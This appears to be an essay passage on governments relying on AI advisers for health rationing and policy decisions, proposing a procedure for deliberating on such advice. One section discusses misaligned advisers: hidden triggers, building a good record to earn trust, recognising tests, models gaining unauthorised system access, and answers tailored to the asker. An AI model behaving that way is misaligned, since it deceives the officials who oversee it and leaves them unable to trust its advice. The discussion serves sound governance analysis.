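Shulman answers the objection that people already ignore good evidence by arguing that leaders can benefit from an adviser without convincing everyone else, and that if even 5% of voters took its advice seriously, they could swing elections. This is plausible, but in one of the experiments described earlier, a bad record did little to stop people following a chatbot's moral advice. A fluent adviser with a bad record might therefore compete quite well with a reliable one.

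A bigger problem with the claim about negligence is that it assumes ignoring good advice leads to a visible failure. That is true in a pandemic, but usually not when politicians fund a drug against advice, as New Zealand's did with Herceptin, because nobody can identify the patients who lose out. For painful tradeoffs like this one, ignoring sound advice can be the safest choice for a politician.

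AI might change this a little. Shulman expects it to make investigation so cheap that watchdogs could check enormous numbers of claims. A watchdog might trace which clinics cut their services after an expensive approval, which would give those clinics' patients evidence to show a reporter.

### Where the forecast ends and the value judgment begins

Suppose a new virus is spreading, and two AI advisers predict exactly the same effects from an eight-week school closure. It would prevent 400 deaths, mostly among people over 70, and a million children would each lose six weeks of learning. That is 15,000 weeks of lost learning for each death prevented. One adviser recommends closing the schools, and the other keeping them open.

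If the forecast is correct, both advisers will have perfect records, so a minister can't use those records to choose between them. They disagree about how much schooling to give up to save a life, and no outcome will show that either was mistaken. Advisers also make value judgments earlier, when they choose what to forecast. These two counted deaths rather than years of life lost, and left out loneliness.

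Being right doesn't entitle anyone to decide for others. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, give the example of a brilliant investor who cares about a friend who wastes money. The investor would manage the friend's finances better, but has no right to take them over.

Shulman's best reply is that disputes about values usually involve many disputes about facts. People once argued that women should be kept out of certain professions because they didn't want to enter them, but a ban would have been unnecessary if that were true. Others predicted that reform would cause social harms that never came. Better evidence would have weakened these arguments sooner.

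Rationing also involves many factual disputes. People disagree about how much health the NHS could buy with the money it spends on new drugs, how long lecanemab's benefit lasts, and how much investment Britain would have lost without the 2026 deal on medicines. An accurate adviser could narrow all of these disputes and might end some, because once the facts are clear, one option can be better on almost any set of values. Buying vaccines early was probably such an option, since it saved both lives and money.

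But other tradeoffs would remain painful even if everyone accepted the facts. Perfect data would not have settled whether enough capped teeth can outweigh an appendectomy. Shulman hopes AI can help here too, by finding rules of reasoning that work on questions with known answers and then applying them to ethics. This could expose inconsistencies like the one in NICE's end-of-life rules between new drugs and palliative wards, but it would not show which value to change. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) point out in *Justifiability and AI* that the facts used to train a model can't determine which ethical principle people should adopt.

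A government has good reason to defer to a reliable adviser's forecasts when the adviser's record covers similar questions, unless officials know something the adviser doesn't. But that record doesn't give officials a reason to accept the adviser's view of how much schooling to give up to save a life.

### The blame shield from both sides

Shulman claims that officials could use AI advice to deflect blame. This would be a real benefit, because officials who fear blame often choose whatever is easiest to defend, even when it does more harm. NICE already gives ministers some of this protection, which has probably let the NHS refuse some drugs that no minister would have dared to refuse alone.

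But the same protection lets officials avoid answering for harm. *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (Lazar 2022) discusses Australia's "Robodebt" system, which sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits based on a rule it should not have applied. The errors did the most harm to those least able to pay. The philosopher Lazar argues that complex systems make it easy to hide which people were responsible. The judge in the humanities grants case rejected that excuse, but most people harmed by a government decision never have their case heard by a judge.

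Whether officials can fairly deflect blame by citing an AI's advice depends on what they are being blamed for. If a minister orders a vaccine because a sound forecast gave it a 60% chance of working, and it fails, the minister had bad luck and can reasonably cite the forecast. But a minister who closes schools has also decided that the deaths prevented are worth the lost learning, and citing the AI's recommendation doesn't answer a parent who disagrees with that judgment.

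This protection from blame could also make officials too obedient. At present they may get more blame for acting boldly than for doing nothing. With a trusted adviser, they would get the most blame for departing from its advice, so an official might sign a recommendation despite having a good reason to doubt it. Shulman treats this pressure as an advantage, and it would help by discouraging bad overrides, but it would discourage good ones just as much.

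In some countries the law already limits how far officials can rely on someone else's judgment. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) describes the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, in which a minister had to consider representations on an Aboriginal heritage site but relied on a summary instead. The judges held that staff could help the minister understand the material, but the minister had to know its contents and form a view of them. Pasquale, a law professor, would apply the same principle to AI.

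That rule would be hard to follow in a busy office. Pasquale cites another case with more than 700 pages of submissions and accepts that a minister needn't read every page, only the core arguments that might decide the matter. Nevada, by contrast, plans to use AI to draft rulings on disputed unemployment claims, with a human referee reviewing and signing each one. It hopes to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes, which is enough to read a ruling but probably not enough to check it against a hearing transcript.

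### Lazar's publicity objection

Lazar starts from the idea that power over other people conflicts with their freedom and equality. Such power is acceptable only if rules limit it and the community has authorized whoever holds it. People can't enforce those rules or withdraw their authorization unless they can find out how officials use their power. Lazar concludes that any reasonably competent citizen must be able to tell whether officials are using power properly, so officials must explain how they decide.

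To show why secrecy undermines authority, Lazar imagines a town that uses a secret computer system to appoint 1,000 litter constables. The system keeps no record of its choices. One of the constables orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. The constable can't prove the appointment and you can't check it, so Lazar thinks the town has failed to give the constable any authority over you.

An AI adviser doesn't hold power in this way, because officials still decide. If they can explain a decision themselves, it matters less that nobody fully understands how the adviser reached its recommendation. The objection applies when their only explanation is that the AI is usually right.

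One reply is that accuracy matters more than explanation, since most patients would choose a treatment that works over one that doctors understand better. Lazar answers that government often lacks what makes this reasonable in medicine, where trials can verify that a treatment works, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and both want the same thing. Rationing has only some of these features. Trials can test whether a drug works, but they don't measure what other patients lost when the NHS paid for it, and those patients don't want the same thing as the people who got the drug.

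Another reply is that human committees don't explain themselves fully either. Oregon's commissioners moved most of the lines on their list by hand, and NICE's committee accepted an estimate of infusion costs that it could not fully check. Lazar thinks institutions can still show what evidence they used, what procedure they followed and whether they treated similar cases alike, even if nobody knows exactly how each member reasoned.

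Babic and colleagues go further, arguing that people can trust a reliable AI system nobody can explain, provided there is a good ethical justification for who gains and who loses from its use. They compare AI decisions with a trial judge's ruling. An appeals court reviews the reasons the judge gave and doesn't ask what really moved the judge, who may not know.

This seems right about a single decision, but one good justification proves little, because a language model can write a respectable justification for almost anything. The better test is whether the adviser treats similar cases alike. This is easier to check with an AI than with a committee, because officials can run the AI again with one fact changed, as the surgeons did with the liver score, while a committee can't forget the first case and decide it afresh.

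### Binns's public reason objection

Even a full explanation may rest on values that the people affected reject. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, asks whose standards should then prevail. Accountability becomes a formality if decision-makers need only meet their own standards, but if they must satisfy those of every person affected, anyone with unusual views could block even the most careful system.

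Binns draws on the idea of public reason from political philosophy to argue that those who use an algorithm must justify it by standards of evidence and value that all reasonable people could accept. It isn't enough for the justification to be true. Binns quotes the philosopher David Estlund, who wrote that even if the Pope has "a pipeline to God's will", atheists should not be coerced on the basis of Catholic doctrine. Similarly, even if an AI adviser is right about how much a year of life is worth, the government still owes patients a reason they could accept, beyond saying that the AI knew best.

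Public reason often fails to produce an answer. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of software that predicts who will commit another crime. Reasonable people disagree about how many harmless people to detain to prevent one more offense, and no shared principle settles the question. Accountability for reasonableness also often fails to produce an answer in such cases.

Stone and Mittelstadt rely on democratic authorization for questions that argument can't resolve, because it gives each citizen equal influence over them. On that view, an elected minister may choose between the two advisers on school closures, provided the minister does so openly. Public reason can still exclude some advice, such as a recommendation that gave less weight to patients of one religion, however accurate its forecasts were. Human committees can also fail the test of public reason, as NICE may have done with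 its £50,000 limit for drugs at the end of life.

### What changes when the adviser is not a formula

A committee that doubts the result of a cost-per-QALY formula has to find the doubtful input and change it. An AI adviser can identify which assumption matters most, respond to questions and objections, and revise its recommendation. For example, it could point out that the company's model assumes the drug keeps working after treatment stops, then show the result without that assumption. This would greatly help a committee short of time.

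However, the adviser's values are much harder to find out. Critics of Oregon's first list could look up how much the scale subtracted for a cough. An AI adviser's values come from its training and instructions, and they may change with the wording of a question. Officials can try to infer them by asking about hundreds of invented drugs and seeing where its recommendations switch from yes to no. If it approves drugs for children at £50,000 per QALY and rejects them for adults at £30,000, it is giving children extra weight, even if its stated policy is to treat patients equally.

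The adviser may also be more persuasive than its evidence justifies, as the experiments on moral advice suggest. It can surround a weak estimate with a page of sensible argument. A formula doesn't have this problem, because its estimate of cost per QALY looks the same whether it is weak or strong, and the committee has to ask about the evidence.

An AI adviser's mistakes can also spread further. Lazar notes that one American company's choice about how to define fairness in its software could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions. Suppose ten government departments each have a 10% chance of making a serious mistake. If they work independently, the chance that all ten are wrong at once is one in ten billion. If they all rely on the same model, it could be one in ten. The average number of mistakes is the same, but when the model is wrong, no department is left to disagree. NICE's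 threshold also affects every drug it appraises, but critics can at least see the number and dispute it.

### An adviser with aims of its own

Unlike a formula, an AI adviser might have aims that its developers never intended, which researchers call misalignment. Shulman raises a simpler version of this worry. If a government asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, its maker, and the answer strongly favors the company, officials would be right to wonder why. Shulman also says nobody can yet rule out that a model from another company or country has a hidden trigger that would change whose interests it serves.

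Developers cannot yet rule out misalignment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, judged in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed that judgment in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

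METR's reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it removed nothing. A deeper review might have been more or less reassuring.

An AI's limited ability gives governments little reassurance, because officials will want the most capable adviser they can get. The review also concerned catastrophes, and an adviser could tilt thousands of recommendations slightly toward its developer's interests without causing anything so obvious.

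A good record doesn't rule out hidden aims, because an adviser that had them would have every reason to forecast honestly for years to earn the trust it needed. Anthropic says one limitation of its own assessment is that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes, so good behavior under testing may not carry over to real decisions.

Motivated reasoning is a less dramatic fault, but it may matter more from day to day. An adviser with this fault might settle on a conclusion and then find arguments for it, as people do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The company blames poor operational security and two faults in the models, one of which is "motivated reasoning".

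Human advisers have aims too. Drug companies, for example, supply most of the comments on NICE's methods, but NICE knows what they want and can allow for it. Officials would not know an AI adviser's aims, so they would not know which way to correct its advice.

Shulman suggests that when nobody fully trusts an AI adviser, officials could use a weaker model that they do trust to cross-examine it, since checking an argument is often easier than finding it. This would work best on calculations and evidence. It would be less effective at revealing a slanted value judgment, which may not contain any error for the weaker model to find.

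### Does an algorithm deliberate?

Küçükuncular and Culyer's distinction between deliberation and an algorithm is easy to apply to NICE's severity table, which can't respond to a complaint. It is harder to apply to an AI adviser, which can argue with a committee, concede a point and change its recommendation. If deliberating just means weighing reasons and answering objections, some algorithms now deliberate, often better than a tired committee.

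Pasquale resists this, partly because language models only predict the next word. That is a weak reason to discount their arguments, since a committee can check whether an objection is sound without knowing how the system produced it. He also argues that AI has no experience to help it understand what a refusal means to the person refused. This argument is stronger, though NICE committees are often guessing at that too, which is why they invite patients to speak.

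A stronger reason to keep the distinction is that the adviser is not responsible for the result. Committee members have to settle on one recommendation and defend it, as Andy Fox did before the appeal panel on the Alzheimer's drugs. An AI adviser can argue for a drug to one person and against it to another, and will not have to explain either answer to a patient.

Deliberation has to involve the responsible officials for a substantive reason, not just by definition. Suppose officials watch two copies of a model debate a refusal well, then sign whatever the winner recommends. Every objection may have been answered, but none of the officials has had to say how much they think the patients' loss matters.

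## A procedure for deliberating on AI advice

Officials who receive AI advice need a procedure that gives them figures they can check and then requires them to state how much each loss matters. Most of the cases in the table did not involve AI, but together they show many of the ways such a procedure can fail.

| Case | Who set the values | Who judged the output | Who could appeal | Who could override | How errors came to light |
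|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon's list | Commissioners, drawing on a survey and public meetings | The same commissioners | Critics could object at public hearings | Legislators could move the line but not change the order | Outsiders checked the published figures |
| NICE | NICE's board, public surveys and, since 2026, ministers | A committee, after academics had tested the model | Companies, patient groups and other consultees | Ministers, by funding a drug separately | Academic reviews, appeals and a court case |
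| Herceptin in New Zealand | PHARMAC, within a fixed budget | PHARMAC | Patients, by going to court | The incoming government | A court ruling and later trials |
| UK liver score | The scheme's designers | Surgeons, but only for the patient the score had picked | Nobody, against the ranking | Nobody, for a particular liver | Outside surgeons recalculated the scores |
| US humanities grants | A presidential order and DOGE's question to ChatGPT | Nobody | Nobody, short of suing | The acting chair, on paper | A lawsuit |

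In nearly every case, somebody built a value judgment into the method before anyone saw a result, and most people heard about it only after it had hurt someone. Outsiders found many of the worst errors, but only once they had the figures, the formula or the officials' emails.

The cases differ most in whether the people who spotted a mistake could correct it. Oregon's commissioners disliked their own ranking and replaced it, while the surgeons who found the liver score's problem with cancer could only publish a paper. They also differ in whether the people who lost out knew it. Liver patients and grant holders could find out and complain, but the patients who lose care when NICE approves a drug cannot, so a right of appeal does not help them.

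### Eight steps and the cases behind them

1. **An elected body sets the value rule before the advice arrives.** A value rule says how to weigh one kind of harm or benefit against another. NICE wrote its end-of-life rules after a protest.
2. **The adviser reports its forecasts separately from its values.** Oregon published each part of its calculation, while DOGE asked ChatGPT for a yes or a no.
3. **A second team tests the analysis on a copy it can run.** Eisai had to go to court to get a working version of NICE's spreadsheet.
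4. **A committee with both knowledge and authority deliberates.** In the grants case, nobody had both.
5. **Somebody represents the people who would be harmed, including those nobody can identify.** Hardly anyone speaks for the patients who lose care when NICE approves a drug.
6. **Officials publish their reasons and the harm they expect.** British ministers raised NICE's threshold without saying how much health they expected other patients to lose.
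7. **People who lose can appeal to someone who did not make the decision.** Sarah Meredith had nowhere to take her complaint about the liver score.
8. **Officials monitor the results and set a date to reconsider.** The Cancer Drugs Fund lacked the data to show whether it worked.

The steps of publishing reasons and hearing appeals come directly from the accountability for reasonableness framework. The other steps mostly address questions it leaves open, such as who checks the numbers and who speaks for people who can't take part.

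### Closing twelve emergency departments

Suppose a region has 40 small emergency departments. An AI adviser recommends closing 12 of them and moving their staff to larger hospitals, which have too few senior doctors at night. It forecasts that this would prevent 300 deaths a year at the larger hospitals and cause 60 among people who must travel further. On these invented figures, 240 fewer people would die each year.

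**The value rule.** Some years earlier, the region's legislature decided that officials should count every death equally, whether a reorganization causes it or prevents it, and that no reorganization may raise the yearly risk of death in any district by more than 2 in 10,000. The limit keeps a few places from bearing most of the harm while everyone else gains. People could reasonably dispute both parts, but the legislators debated them before anyone knew which towns would lose a department.

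**Forecasts and values.** The adviser has to give ranges as well as its best estimates. It puts the deaths avoided at 50 to 400 and the deaths caused at 40 to 90. In the worst case, the closures would avoid 50 deaths and cause 90, a net loss of 40 lives a year. The headline figure of 240 did not show this possibility. The adviser also has to list what it left out, such as disability among survivors and the strain on families who must travel to a distant hospital.

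The second team finds that the worst case is more likely than it looked. It requires both forecasts to be wrong at once, which would be unlikely if their errors were unrelated, but both could go wrong for the same reason. If the larger hospitals couldn't cope with the extra patients, longer waits would cancel much of the benefit, and people from the closed districts would get sicker while ambulances queued outside.

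The team then runs the analysis for each district. Two remote departments account for half of the deaths the closures would cause, but only 40 of the 300 deaths the closures would prevent.

| Plan | Deaths avoided each year | Deaths caused each year | Net lives saved, best estimate | Net lives saved, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close all 12 | 300 (50 to 400) | 60 (40 to 90) | 240 | −40 |
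| Close 10 and keep the 2 remote ones | 260 (45 to 350) | 30 (20 to 40) | 230 | 5 |

The team should also check whether the advice depends on who is asking. In AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, researchers asked a language model to help the offices of two German politicians prepare for a hearing on AI regulation. The model told the politician who favored strong regulation that the evidence supported it, and told the one who was worried about regulation the opposite. It gave both answers with medium confidence, although the researchers had asked for an evidence-based answer each time. In another test, a model rated an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to a university institute, but at 0.58 when the same words were attributed to a foundation that opposes nuclear power. These were small tests, and AlgorithmWatch notes that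 such reversals did not happen every time. But the team would need only minutes to ask a question in the name of a minister who wants the closures, and then again in the name of one who campaigned against them.

**The committee.** Committee members read the forecasts and write down their preferred plan before seeing the adviser's recommendation, because experiments suggest that deciding first reduces over-reliance on AI advice. Each department serves 50,000 people. In the two remote districts, the closures would cause 30 deaths a year among 100,000 people, an added risk of 3 in 10,000, which exceeds the legislature's limit. In the other ten districts, the added risk would average 0.6 in 10,000.

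The committee asks the adviser whether extra ambulances would bring the remote districts under the limit, and the answer is no. The committee recommends closing ten departments and keeping the other two open. It has to report that, on the best estimate, keeping those two open would lead to ten more deaths a year. Legislators can then decide whether they still want the limit.

**The people who would be harmed.** A paid advocate would argue the case of the 260 people a year whose deaths the closures might prevent, because nobody else will speak for them, while the towns that might lose a department will have marches, a local newspaper and a politician. Here the advocate would mostly support the AI's advice, but would also ask about people whom the towns' campaigns may overlook, such as those who live alone and have no car.

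**Published reasons.** Officials publish the table, the questions they asked the adviser and the version of the system they used. They also state that about 30 people a year will probably die because of the closures. Few politicians would want to sign that statement, but the public cannot judge the decision without it.

Keeping the questions on record is hard because governments can define official use narrowly. When AlgorithmWatch asked for the prompts of Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in that role, though he had told a newspaper that he often used them for one or two hours a day to structure ideas. The British government released a short list of a minister's ChatGPT prompts, then rejected broader requests as "vexatious".

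**Appeals.** One town shows that the adviser assumed a road was open all year, although it floods every winter. The appeal panel sends back only that closure, and the department stays open if the correct journey times push the added risk above 2 in 10,000. The advocate could also have appealed if the committee had dropped a closure for no good reason.

**Monitoring.** The region closes four departments first and compares them with the six due to close later. The forecast implies about 12 extra deaths a year among the 200,000 people who live near those four. But roughly 2,000 of those people would die in an ordinary year, and chance alone could easily make that number 45 higher or lower, so counting deaths would not show whether the forecast was right. Officials would have to track things that change sooner and more clearly, such as journey times, deaths before arrival and waits at the larger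 hospitals. They also set a date, two years away, after which any further closures need a new decision.

### Refusing the advice

Elected officials should be free to refuse a recommendation from the adviser or the committee, but they should have to say which fact or value they dispute. A health minister who rejects the ten closures might argue that the forecast relies on data from cities, where ambulances travel shorter distances, and other people can check that. Or the minister might argue that a death the government causes is worse than one it fails to prevent. Many people believe this, but the closures would avoid 260 deaths and cause 30, so the minister would have to give each death caused as much weight as nearly nine deaths avoided.

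Saying "Local people are angry" would not be enough. A minister who thinks a town's consent matters more than 230 lives a year may say so, and voters can respond.

The UK's Climate Change Act of 2008 already contains a duty of this kind. Parliament has set a target of net zero emissions by 2050, and the independent Climate Change Committee recommends a limit on emissions, known as a carbon budget, for each five-year period until then. The committee must give reasons for its advice. If the government sets a budget at a different level, or later alters one in a way that departs from the advice, it must publish its own reasons.

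Governments have followed the advice closely. In 2009 the first three budgets followed the committee's recommendations, and NS Energy reported that the fifth was also based on the committee's advice. The government had promised to look again at the fourth budget in 2014, and its *Review of the Fourth Carbon Budget* kept the original limit, as the committee had advised. On 2 June 2026 ministers proposed a seventh budget of 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for 2038 to 2042, about 87% below 1990 levels. Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 2nd June 2026* (2026) records that they agreed with the committee's advice on the level. Parliament passed the budget into law on 24 June, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026). No government seems to have set a budget at a level the committee opposed, so the duty to explain a departure remains largely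 untested.

Perhaps the duty works by making a weak refusal embarrassing. But accepting a carbon budget is also easy. The Climate Change Committee explains that governments set budgets at least 12 years ahead, so the ministers who accept a limit will rarely be in office when it applies. Ministers would surely refuse advice to close an emergency department more often, because the closure would hurt people within weeks. In the committee's *Response to the Government’s Seventh Carbon Budget target* (2026), its chair, Nigel Topping, said that the government "must make its own pathway" to the target, and choosing that pathway involves most of the painful choices.

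The Act doesn't say how specific the reasons must be, so a minister could probably satisfy it with generalities. The duty would suit AI advice better if officials had to name the disputed fact or value and estimate the harm they expect from refusing.

Officials should also have to give reasons when they accept the advice. If only refusals need a written justification, tired officials will accept the advice to avoid writing one. AlgorithmWatch is drafting a similar principle, under which officials must show how they "challenged or accepted the AI's choices".

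### What the law requires now

Current rules on government AI mostly protect individuals from decisions about them personally.

The European Union's AI Act has the strictest rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Authorities that use one must assign trained people who have the power to oversee it and can override it. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, anyone seriously affected by a decision can demand an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. But amendments published on EUR-Lex in July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk public services from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. For systems already in use by then, public authorities have until 2 August 2030.

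Those duties would probably not apply to advice about closing the emergency departments. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding whether individuals are eligible for public services and dispatching emergency responders. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives a system that divides limited home-care hours among eligible people as an example of a high-risk system, but excludes one that identifies flood-prone regions and suggests what to do about them. None of its examples concerns closing a hospital department, but the flood system seems to be the closest match.

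Canada's rules depend on how much harm a decision could do. Under the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about reducing it, and its answers place the system on one of four levels. From the second level up, outside experts must review the system and the department must publish at least a summary of what they found. At the higher levels, a person must make the final decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in 2024, also reserves the government's right to test a supplier's software and to let outsiders audit it, without which a second team could do little.

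The directive applies even when the system only recommends and an official decides. But it covers only administrative decisions, meaning those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. For systems "supporting policy decisions", the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* suggests that departments consider complying voluntarily.

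The UK relies on publicity, requiring central government departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions or deals with the public, as the technology minister Ian Murray (2026) explained in *Government Departments*. Departments can withhold information if publishing it would, for example, endanger safety or harm a company's commercial interests. By about April 2026 there were 125 records, according to the *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*.

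| | EU AI Act | Canada's directive | UK transparency records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Trained people who can override the system | A person makes the final decision at higher levels | None required by the records |
| Explanation | On request, to the person affected | With a refusal, to the person affected | A public description of the tool |
| Contest | Complaint to a regulator | Departments must tell people how to challenge a decision | No new right |
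| Advice on closing 12 departments | Probably outside the high-risk rules | Voluntary | Probably covered |

The UK rules require the least of the three, but they are the only ones that would probably cover the advice on emergency departments. The record would describe the tool and not what it recommended or why officials agreed. Ordinary law would still apply, including any duty to consult local people, and opponents could challenge the decision in court. But someone refused ten hours of home care could have a clearer right to learn what the AI did than the residents of a town that lost its emergency department.

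There is some logic to this, since an individual can use an explanation to appeal, while governments are supposed to answer to voters for their policies. But voters can hold a minister to account for following AI advice only if they know what the advice was.

Recent proposals would close part of the gap. In *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for the British digital rights organization Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) calls for impact assessments before a system goes into use, regular audits, and an independent regulator answerable to Parliament. Approval for high-risk systems would expire after a set time unless officials renewed it. Mackenzie-Gray Scott also insists that individuals should not be responsible for spotting bad systems, which is sensible given how much Meredith had to find out alone.

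Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* mainly covers US military and police uses of AI. It proposes logging all government use of AI as official records and giving Congress's auditors more capacity. It also suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, the agency that once tested Oregon's survey for Congress, to give legislators a second team of their own alongside the auditors. None of these proposals would require officials to say which value they had applied, so they would work best alongside a duty to give reasons.

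### Cost, delay and capture

The procedure would cost money that could save lives elsewhere. If it cost £2 million for the emergency departments, then at the UK health department's figure of £15,000 per QALY, other patients would lose about 133 QALYs. If each prevented death is worth ten QALYs, the procedure would have to prevent 14 deaths to justify its cost. That seems achievable for a decision involving hundreds of deaths a year, but not for most government decisions.

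Delay is a more serious objection. On the adviser's best estimate, each month of waiting leads to 20 deaths, so a six-month procedure would lead to 120. Suppose the only other possibility is the worst case, in which officials who rushed into the closures would take ten years to undo them, and 400 people would die as a result. Even if the procedure always caught the mistake, a six-month delay would be worthwhile only if the chance of the worst case were above about 23%. For a three-month procedure, the chance would have to be above 13%.

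This calculation leaves out some benefits of waiting. The procedure can improve a good plan, and a court might delay a rushed one for more than three months. But the calculation is still a strong reason to set a deadline. Several steps can also run at once. The second team and the advocate can start on the same day, and the region can begin with the closures that nobody seriously disputes.

Organized groups would try to capture the procedure, as NICE's consultations suggest. The emergency department case would attract hospital unions, ambulance companies and the firm that sells the AI adviser. Setting the value rule early helps, because a town can't easily lobby for a favorable rule before it knows it will need one. But an industry knows its interests years ahead and would lobby the legislature instead. Paying the advocate, keeping people with a stake off the committee and answering each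 argument once, however many people submit it, would reduce the problem but not remove it.

### Urgent decisions and small ones

In an emergency, officials may have to act on the advice the same day. They should then publish a short statement of the facts and values they relied on. The decision should lapse automatically after perhaps 30 days unless the committee confirms it, because governments often find reasons to extend temporary measures. Legislators can also make some value judgments before a crisis. For example, they could decide roughly how much schooling they would give up to prevent a death in a pandemic. Ministers would then only have to apply that decision or explain why they didn't.

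Most decisions don't need the full procedure. It is worth the trouble when following the advice would foreseeably cause deaths or other serious and lasting harm, officials could not easily reverse the decision, and no existing value rule settles the matter. Advice to rearrange ambulance shifts for a month or to replace a drug with a cheaper copy would not qualify. A short questionnaire like Canada's could identify the decisions that qualify.

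Decisions about one person, such as whether to approve a benefit claim, need an explanation and a quick appeal instead of a committee. When an adviser makes thousands of small recommendations under the same rule, officials should put the rule through the full procedure once and then check a sample of the results. They should also judge related decisions by their combined size. Otherwise a ministry could avoid scrutiny by closing the 12 emergency departments one at a time.
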